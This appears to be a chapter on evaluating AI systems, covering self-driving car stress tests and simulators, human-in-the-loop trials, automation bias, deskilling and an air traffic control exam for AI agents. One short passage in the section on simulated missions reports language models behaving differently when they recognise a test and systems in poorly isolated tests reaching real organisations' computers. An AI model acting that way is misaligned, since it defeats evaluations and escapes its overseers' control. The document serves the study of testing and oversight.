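Adaptive stress testing instead aims to find the most likely ways for the software to fail. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues published a version for self-driving cars in 2018. At each step of a simulated drive, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. After each drive, the algorithm uses a score to choose better disturbances for the next one.

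The score heavily penalises a drive that ends without a crash. It also adds the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, which ranks drives in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian who sprints into the road, a disturbance that occurs in one crossing in 10,000. Suppose it also hits a pedestrian who steps out slightly early (one in 20) if a sensor misses her for half a second (one in 100). If those two events are independent, their joint probability is one in 2,000, so the second crash gets the better score, and engineers would probably want to fix it first.

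A crash count from such a search is not a failure rate. If the algorithm produces 300 crashes in 5,000 drives, the 6 per cent mostly reflects how well the algorithm learned to cause crashes, and a longer search would give a different figure. The probability of the most likely crash isn't the failure rate either, because the software may also crash in many other ways. Importance sampling can correct for exaggerating the frequency of crashes because the testers know *q* for every drive, but an ordinary stress test can't. If a search finds no crash, a better search might still find one.

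Some crashes that a search finds are unavoidable. When Feng and colleagues trained eight surrounding vehicles only to cause crashes, three of them boxed in the car being tested. Before changing the software, engineers should check whether a good driver could have avoided the crash.

Kusano and colleagues identify another problem with adaptive search. It chooses different scenarios for each software version, so a developer can't easily tell whether a new version is better or was merely tested on easier scenarios. Waymo therefore compared versions on a fixed set of scenarios and looked for unknown failures with other simulations, including reruns of old road logs with new software.

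### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

The fixed set covered emergencies that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo compared its software with a model of a human driver who is always unimpaired and watching the danger, which no real driver is. When researchers put the model in the place of the driver who had to respond in reconstructed fatal collisions, it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk. The testers also gave the model an unfair advantage by trying braking, swerving left and swerving right and counting only the best result.

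This makes the benchmark harder to match than an average driver, though Waymo itself chose the model's reaction times. Waymo set shorter times for emergencies involving pedestrians and cyclists than for those involving vehicles.

Kusano and colleagues describe how the company prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its logs showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and large groups were 50 times as common in San Francisco. The team added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. Staff acted out many scenarios on a closed track while a car recorded the sensor data. Engineers could then change the other road users' positions or speeds in the simulator to turn a safe encounter into an emergency.

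The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The team sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to cause no more collisions and no more serious-injury events in each group than the model driver. It also had to meet both limits across all vehicle scenarios and, separately, across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, so that good results with cars could not offset poor results with cyclists.

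The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, don't report the collision counts that would show by how much. The pass also doesn't imply a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. The tests left out sensor failures and dangers that the car itself creates, so they would have missed a fault like the illegal passing of school buses in Texas.

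In one group of pedestrian scenarios, Waymo's new software version had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Examination showed that the new version braked early and hard where the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no change. This may have been right, and the software still met the limit, but Waymo made that judgement after seeing the worse result.

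### Generated driving worlds

Developers have since extended both approaches. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues the work on trained traffic. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) treats learned searches for failures as an established way to test self-driving cars.

The larger change is in how developers make the simulated world. Waymo announced its World Model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a huge, varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

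Engineers can control the generated world by making the car take a different route from the recorded one, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The company's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

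This removes a limitation of the 2022 tests, which relied mainly on scenes that staff could act out. But Waymo's announcement does not report how closely the generated data match real data. The system learned about elephants from video and has to infer what lidar would record. If the fleet has never encountered an event, Waymo has no recording of its own to compare with the generated data.

Bloomberg Government describes the generated worlds as a way to train the driving software. A developer should reserve some worlds for testing, because testing the software on the worlds used to train it would repeat the mistake of training a benefits tool on its test claims.

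### Checking the simulator

Liu and David (2025) point out in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* that simulations often leave out friction, changes in light and sensor delays. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the "reality gap". The most direct way to measure it is to run the same software through the same scenario on a track and in the simulator.

Before comparing simulated and real runs, the team should decide how large a difference it will accept. It might require the simulated car to stop within half a metre of the real car's stopping point in 95 per cent of paired runs. If the team waited for the results, it might see errors of 80 centimetres and conclude that a metre was close enough. The team should also apply the tolerance to later tests. If the simulated car stops 30 centimetres from a pedestrian and the simulator can be wrong by 50 centimetres, the team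 should treat the run as a possible collision.

Before each launch of driverless operation, Waymo repeated about 70 of its scenarios on a track, with soft dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. A specialist sat behind the wheel but let the car hit the dummy if the software failed to stop. Waymo required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulator that exaggerates danger is more likely to meet both criteria.

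These criteria are still fairly loose. The simulator could produce the right number of collisions in the wrong scenarios, and the second criterion allows nearly half the runs to be too optimistic. Comparing the outcome of each pair would be stricter. Even if the team had chosen the 70 pairs at random and all of them agreed, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the simulator gets fewer than about 4 per cent of such scenarios wrong.

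Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. The results for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5 per cent for collisions or 0.6 per cent for serious-injury events. This shows that the simulator is consistent but not that it is accurate, since a simulator with the wrong tyre grip would produce the same error in every run.

Sensitivity analysis helps with errors of that kind. The team varies each uncertain input within its plausible range and checks whether the outcome changes. A car at 30 miles an hour needs about 12.8 metres to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second, and about 15 metres if it slows by 6. If the team doesn't know the road's grip more precisely than that, it can't claim to predict the stopping point within half a metre. The team can measure the grip more precisely, or require the software to pass at the lower value.

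Evidence from paired runs applies only to similar conditions. Tests with soft dummies on a track provide little evidence about a heavy lorry at motorway speed. Kusano and colleagues expect lorry developers to rely more on fully synthetic scenarios because some manoeuvres are too fast for the movable dummy vehicles. They say that relying on these scenarios requires validated sensor simulation.

### The UN's credibility requirements

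On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for fully automated vehicles and expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules are identical under two agreements. The United States and China voted for the version that does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria. The rules combine simulation with track tests and driving on real roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the forum, had already included principles for judging simulation tools in its driver-assistance regulation.

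According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal submitted two weeks before the vote would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Assessors could also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests, including tests outside the approved operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs adds that these tests should stay within what the simulator can credibly model. For example, an assessor testing how a car behaves in snow would need a simulator validated for snow.

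The rules probably won't settle how accurate a simulator has to be. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 one of the leaders of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, assurance case and monitoring than on strict pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a separate workshop in May listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters that still needed agreement. This leaves room for simulators with different purposes, but much then depends on the assessor's ability to challenge a manufacturer's choices.

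### Events nobody imagined

Critics of simulation object that a simulator leaves out whatever its makers did not think of. For example, a simulation with a bus, its stop arm and several children, but no remote agent, could not have reproduced the wrong answer that Waymo's remote agent gave in Austin, however realistic the images were.

Developers reply that driving on real roads keeps adding scenarios. Kusano and colleagues tested this by reviewing 419 simulated collisions, each starting from a real moment when a safety driver took over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the team hadn't included. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps.

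The review is evidence for both sides. The process found the gaps before the cars drove without anyone behind the wheel, but a company with more than ten years of road tests had still missed a quarter of the events. Kusano and colleagues say that the set of scenarios converges on a representative one. Showing this would take a series of reviews in which the share of new events kept falling, for example from 25 per cent to 10 and then to 3.

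Even then, road tests mostly reveal common events. If something happens once in ten million miles, a test fleet that drives a million miles has about a 90 per cent chance of never meeting it, and passengers or pedestrians may be the first to encounter it. Generated worlds can help if an engineer thinks to ask for the event or an automatic search happens to produce it. A developer can also count the new scenarios each month of driving adds, and delay expansion to new streets while the number remains high.

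## How trials with human operators work, and whether people catch AI errors

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on a person. In Nevada a referee checks the tool's recommendations, and in Austin a remote agent responded to a query from the robotaxi about the school bus. Recorded cases and simulators can show how often the system errs, but not how many of its errors the person corrects or how many of its correct outputs the person replaces with wrong ones. Testers measure this in human-in-the-loop trials, in which experts operate, supervise or judge the system.

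### Three roles for people

A user of advice, such as the Nevada referee, sees the AI's output and then makes the decision herself. The trial compares her final decisions with the correct answers.

A supervisor lets the system act and steps in when something goes wrong, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. The trial measures whether she notices a fault and how quickly she responds, since the right response may be useless if it comes two seconds late.

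An expert judge marks the system's work but doesn't affect the outcome. For example, she might grade summaries of intelligence reports, and testers would use her marks to score the system. Testers should hide from her which summaries came from AI. They should also have several judges mark some of the same summaries, because mistaken marks distort the system's score just as mistaken labels do in a test on recorded cases.

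A radiologist who grades AI reports in a quiet room will probably find more errors than she would with 80 scans to read before lunch. A developer therefore shouldn't use expert judges' results as evidence that ordinary users will catch the same errors.

### Designing the comparison

A complete trial measures the people alone, the AI alone and both together. An agency needs the result for people alone to tell whether the tool helps its staff, and the result for the AI alone to tell whether the staff improve on the tool. Researchers often don't measure the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 included that measurement.

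In a within-subject design, each participant works both with and without the tool, while in a between-subject design, one group works with it and another without. A within-subject trial needs far fewer participants because it cancels out differences in skill between people. Suppose caseworkers' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the tool raises it by 3 points. A between-subject trial needs about 350 caseworkers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If each person's scores with and without the tool are closely correlated (0.8), a within-subject trial needs about 35.

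But people learn during a trial. If everyone works without the tool first, practice may explain part of the improvement, so testers should vary the order and use different cases of similar difficulty. A between-subjects design is safer when the tool might still change how people work after testers take it away.

An AI tool's natural errors are often too rare to study. If a tool errs in 5 per cent of claims, a caseworker who handles 40 claims a day encounters about two errors. Testers therefore plant errors in closed cases, so that nobody loses benefits. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because a payslip misread by one digit is harder to spot than a denial addressed to the wrong person.

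Planting too many errors makes participants suspicious. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trial in which every third recommendation is wrong will probably overstate how many errors staff would catch in the office. Recruiting more people is better than giving each person more errors. If a hundred caseworkers each see two errors, the trial has 200 chances to test whether people catch them.

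Workload should also be realistic. Larwood and colleagues based their invented air traffic tool on a real incident from December 2023 in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier. A trial that showed controllers one aircraft at a time would not reproduce those conditions. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, which reports on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland security laboratory, recommends testing a tool in a context that matches its use. It suggests, for example, recording data inside the software people already use, which doesn't disturb them.

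### Measuring reliance

Accuracy and time are fairly easy to record. Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire, or by adding a small second task and observing when people start to neglect it. Reliance is harder to measure. If a caseworker accepts 95 per cent of recommendations from a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, she may have rejected only the incorrect ones or chosen at random, so testers have to sort her responses by whether the AI was right.

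| | She follows the AI | She rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Too little reliance |
| AI is wrong | Automation bias | Appropriate rejection |

Even this table doesn't show whether the advice changed her mind. Some researchers therefore ask participants for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. This shows the AI's influence, but it also makes participants think for themselves first, which they may not do at work if the recommendation is already on the screen.

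MITRE built its test harness to collect such measures. According to Robbins and colleagues, testers can configure it for within-subject, between-subject and mixed designs, and choose what it measures. In a trial of the claims tool, they might have it record whether a caseworker opened the payslip before accepting a denial and how long she kept it open, then ask her how confident she was. Testers could tell from the log if she accepted the denial without opening the payslip, but if she did open it, they couldn't tell whether she read it.

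### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system errs in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers check every case and correct 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 30. They also wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The review therefore raises the average total from 50 errors to 58.5.

If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct and *w* the share of correct outputs that they spoil, review reduces the number of errors only if

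*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

At a 5 per cent error rate, *c* has to be more than 19 times *w*. The table shows averages per 1,000 cases, with one part of the example changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of errors | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
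| Reviewers spoil 2% of correct outputs | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| The AI errs in 100 cases | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| The AI errs in 10 cases | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| Reviewers see only 200 doubtful cases, containing 40 errors | 50 | 16 | 4.8 | 38.8 |
| Two independent reviewers must agree to overturn | 50 | 8 | 0.9 | 42.9 |

Human review does more harm as the AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. When the AI errs in only ten cases, the same reviewers more than triple the number of errors. In practice, they might overturn fewer outputs as they came to trust the tool, but they would probably catch fewer errors too.

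Sending people only the doubtful cases works best among the changes that leave the AI making 50 errors. It depends on the system flagging those cases correctly, and nobody reviews the ten errors it makes with high confidence. Requiring two reviewers to agree also helps, but the benefit is smaller than the table shows if both reviewers tend to misread the same documents.

The total also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the AI's 50 errors are all wrongful denials and the reviewers' own mistakes are all wrongful approvals. Review then prevents 20 wrongful denials but adds about 28 wrongful approvals. An agency that considers a wrongful denial at least one and a half times as harmful as a wrongful approval should keep the review, even though it increases the total number of errors.

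A badly designed trial can hide the problem. If testers put errors in half of the 1,000 cases, reviewers with the same habits correct 200 errors and introduce only 15, so the review looks excellent. A small trial can also hide it, because in 100 correct cases, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2 per cent and one who wrongly changes 3 per cent differ by only one case on average.

### What happens when people and AI work together

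*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how both performed together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

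People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In many of these experiments the AI scored higher on its own than with people, but an agency that looked only at the first result would conclude that it should give its staff the tool.

People working with AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One team's experiments showed both outcomes on different tasks, using the same interface and equally accurate AI.

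| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to disregard advice. This is plausible, though their analysis doesn't test it. The result is awkward for oversight because agencies have the most reason to buy a tool where it outperforms their staff, and that is also where staff seem least able to correct it.

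The 2026 analysis repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so it has less evidence on the newest models.

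Neither analysis proves that agencies should remove the human, because results varied widely between experiments. Choosing the better of two measured scores also makes the standard slightly too strict, since the higher score may be partly due to chance. Average performance can hide the rare, severe error that a reviewer is there to stop.

The way people and AI worked together may also be part of the problem. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results. For example, a benefits office could have the tool extract the earnings from each payslip and leave the caseworker to judge whether a relative counts as part of the household.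 But the association might have other causes, so the office would need to test this arrangement against ordinary review.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

In military work, accepting a wrong identification can kill people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds, each time deciding within 7 or 10 seconds whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the stated source, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

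Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who were more skilled at the task also switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

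These figures measure how often people switched their answers, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The fall at the top of the curve is based on few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a useful targeting tool would be wrong less often.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the survey group. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

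The cadets' average score on a trust questionnaire was almost the same as the public's (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), so testers can't use stated trust as a substitute for observed behaviour. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they don't claim to have shown it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the surveys were three years apart. The cadets averaged 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the comparison group averaged 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The advice was also scripted, so the experiment did not test whether officers would notice the more varied errors of a real model.

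The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it may overstate distrust of algorithms. Researchers studying reliance need to separate agreement from refusal, or they may recommend more trust in a tool that people already trust enough.

### Skill after the AI is gone

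A trial lasting an afternoon can't show how months of using a tool affect people. They may lose the ability to do or check the work without help, which researchers call deskilling.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. In late 2021, four clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

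The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the study was observational, and the patients differed before and after. The researchers adjusted for several of these differences but did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

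Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
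|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. With so few doctors, they couldn't rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. People may rely on help more when they expect to have it again.

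Together, the studies suggest only that deskilling is possible, but that is reason enough to measure it. An agency could measure it by having staff decide some cases without the tool every few months and comparing their accuracy with a baseline. It would have to collect that baseline before introducing the tool, because it couldn't do so afterwards.

### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about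 a second before the crash, too late to prevent it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber, which had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, turned off the car's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, and seldom checked recordings of what operators were doing. Uber's safety case depended on the operator staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

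Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway when there was no emergency. Some took about 2 seconds and others more than 20. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 27 metres in that extra second and a half. People respond faster in emergencies, but touching the wheel quickly doesn't mean they have understood the situation.

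Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) examined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated vehicle in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. A trial with ten takeovers in an hour therefore mostly measures people who are expecting the next one. A driver's first takeover after a long, dull drive gives a more realistic result, but each participant can supply only one.

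In most of these experiments, an alarm also sounds when the system fails. In Tempe the system gave no warning until a fraction of a second before the impact, so the operator had to notice the danger herself. Trials of supervisors need to include some failures without an alarm. They should count a failure that nobody notices as a miss, even though it has no response time to include in the average.

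### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Governments often respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. The policies therefore offer false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a person has the final say, and when the tool does harm, the blame falls on that person.

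The Tempe crash fits the last part of this argument. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

Green doesn't want agencies to let algorithms decide alone. He wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting it. In the earlier example, the agency would have to know that its reviewers correct 40 per cent of errors and wrongly change 3 per cent of correct outputs. With those figures, it should not be allowed to count human review as a safeguard against errors.

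One response is to train and test the overseers. An agency could require referees to find a set share of planted errors before they use the tool. The West Point results are only weak evidence that training helps, and a referee who passes the test may become less watchful within months. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which could identify a referee who has begun to approve everything.

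Designers can also change the interface to ask for the referee's own view before showing the recommendation, or to display the transcript passage on which the recommendation relies. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 analysis. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. The agency should therefore test each explanation on cases where the AI is wrong, since a fluent justification may make a wrong denial more convincing.

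A third reply is that oversight fails because agencies give people too little time and authority. A referee with five minutes for each appeal can't reread the transcript of an hour-long hearing, and she may hesitate to overrule the tool if her manager asks her to justify her decision only when she disagrees with it. Giving her more time would probably help, but it would use up some of the savings that led the agency to buy the tool.

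These replies answer Green only if somebody measures whether they work, as he asks. His argument is strongest against rules that require a human but no evidence about her performance. The White House memorandum M-25-21, for example, sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. His argument is weaker against human review in general, because a referee can also hear a claimant explain a fact that no document contains, and can be asked to give reasons for her decision. An agency may want to keep her for those purposes even if she catches few errors, but it would then need some other safeguard against errors.

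## Simulated missions in air traffic control, command and intelligence analysis

A simulated mission is a staged task in an artificial setting that reproduces the data, time pressure and tools of real work. It suits air traffic control because each decision can affect later ones. If a controller turns an aircraft left at noon, it may be in another aircraft's way at ten past, so testers have to run the whole half hour to find out whether the turn was a good idea. An office can instead test a referee on closed appeals because each appeal is a separate task. Simulated missions also suit military planning, because testers can't stage a real battle, and intelligence analysis, because the right answer to a live question may not emerge for years.

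### Building a mission

Test designers need a task whose difficulty they already know. If an AI system handles every aircraft correctly in a newly written exercise, the system may be good or the exercise may be easy. Designers can find out how hard the exercise is by first trying it on people of known ability. Exercises from a training college have already been tried this way.

The data should reach participants as it does at work, in pieces and out of order, with some reports missing. Designers add surprises, such as a closed runway or a pilot who doesn't answer. Everyone should face the same surprises, but a fixed timetable doesn't guarantee this. If a storm closes an airfield at 10.20 and one planner moved her aircraft out at 10.15, she never has to deal with the problem. Designers can instead close whichever airfield she is using.

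The time limit in a simulated mission should match the real job's. A tighter limit favours software, because stress does not affect it, and a looser one hides the speed that may be its main advantage. Participants need training in both the task and the tool, because otherwise the trial measures their unfamiliarity with them. Experts then score the results against criteria written in advance.

Simulated missions for whole teams need many participants. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) recounts an earlier US Army trial in which one team of eight officers did a brigade's planning by hand and another team of eight did it with software. Because there was only one team of each kind, a better leader could have explained any difference between them. The experimenters found no evidence that the software encouraged a "cookbook approach" to planning, but a single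 team is a weak basis for that conclusion.

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so one that behaves well in an obviously artificial exercise may not do so in real work. Testers also have to isolate the exercise from live networks. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that systems in badly isolated tests had reached the computers of real organisations.

### An air traffic exam for software

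In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents a version of the exam that trainee controllers take. The researchers came from the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider.

Trainee controllers at NATS begin with a five-month course that follows the UK aviation regulator's requirements. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway, where a person plays the pilots over the radio, and their final exercises are ones they haven't seen before. Researchers adapted this course for software agents, drawing on 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. Developers could run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the final exercises stayed hidden.

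Each agent took three final exercises of 30 minutes. An instructor watched and graded four areas:

- safety
- controlling, which covers effective instructions to aircraft
- planning
- coordination, which covers whether aircraft leave for the next sector at the agreed place and height

The instructor also wrote down the reasons for each grade. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and rated each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark. The assessor could forgive a small, isolated error but not a repeated flaw in technique. An agent needed a satisfactory rating in every area to pass.

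One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers based on training materials and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, plans a path for every aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the paths in search of safe and efficient ones.

### Checking the simulator and the examiners

The agents took the exam in the researchers' own digital twin, a simulation of a particular real system. If aircraft climbed faster there than in the college simulator, a conflict the examiners had planned might not occur. The researchers therefore replayed human trainees' instructions from the college simulator in the digital twin and compared the resulting flight paths.

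The researchers accepted errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, limits that the instructors had suggested. In the three exercises, 100, 97.9 and 92.1 per cent of aircraft were within both limits. They checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure that the larger errors would not create or remove a conflict.

The limits are fairly generous, at half the minimum distances that controllers must keep between aircraft. Two aircraft each 2.5 miles out of place, in opposite directions, could use up the whole 5-mile minimum. But the average errors were much smaller, at about a quarter of a mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically.

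This check compared one simulator with another, so it shows that the agents took nearly the same exam as the trainees, but not that either simulator matches real aircraft. It also used only instructions from human trainees, so it provides less evidence about unusual routes Falcon might choose.

The researchers also checked how consistently the instructors graded. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The mean rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means that two instructors ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. The instructors agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs.

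A correlation of 0.59 is well above chance, but an agent's grade on a single run still depends partly on which instructor marks it. Averaging the marks of a panel would reduce this dependence. By a standard approximation, the average marks of two separate panels of seven instructors would correlate at about 0.9.

### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

The table shows whether the assessor rated each area satisfactory.

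| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which an aircraft hadn't reached its agreed exit height, one of them by a wide margin. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height.

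Hawk failed on safety even though it never let aircraft get closer than the minimum distance. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow.

Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the path of another cruising at 30,000 feet. The controller can clear it to 29,000 feet and let it climb further once the two have passed. This ensures that they stay safely apart, because they will remain separated by 1,000 feet even if her radio then fails. Alternatively, she can clear it straight to 33,000 feet, expecting it to cross eight miles behind the other aircraft. This usually works, but a slow response from the pilot or a change in the wind could reduce the eight miles to four.

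The result also shows why expert scoring is useful. The three exercises lasted 90 minutes in total, with no loss of separation. The calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to car deaths puts the rate of such losses below about two an hour, with 95 per cent confidence, but two an hour would be disastrous in real airspace. The assessor found seven faults in the same 90 minutes by looking at technique.

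Hawk's improvement may be partly specific to the exercises in the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three final exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same ones again in August, after its developers had read detailed criticism of its first attempt. New exercises would better test whether it had improved in general.

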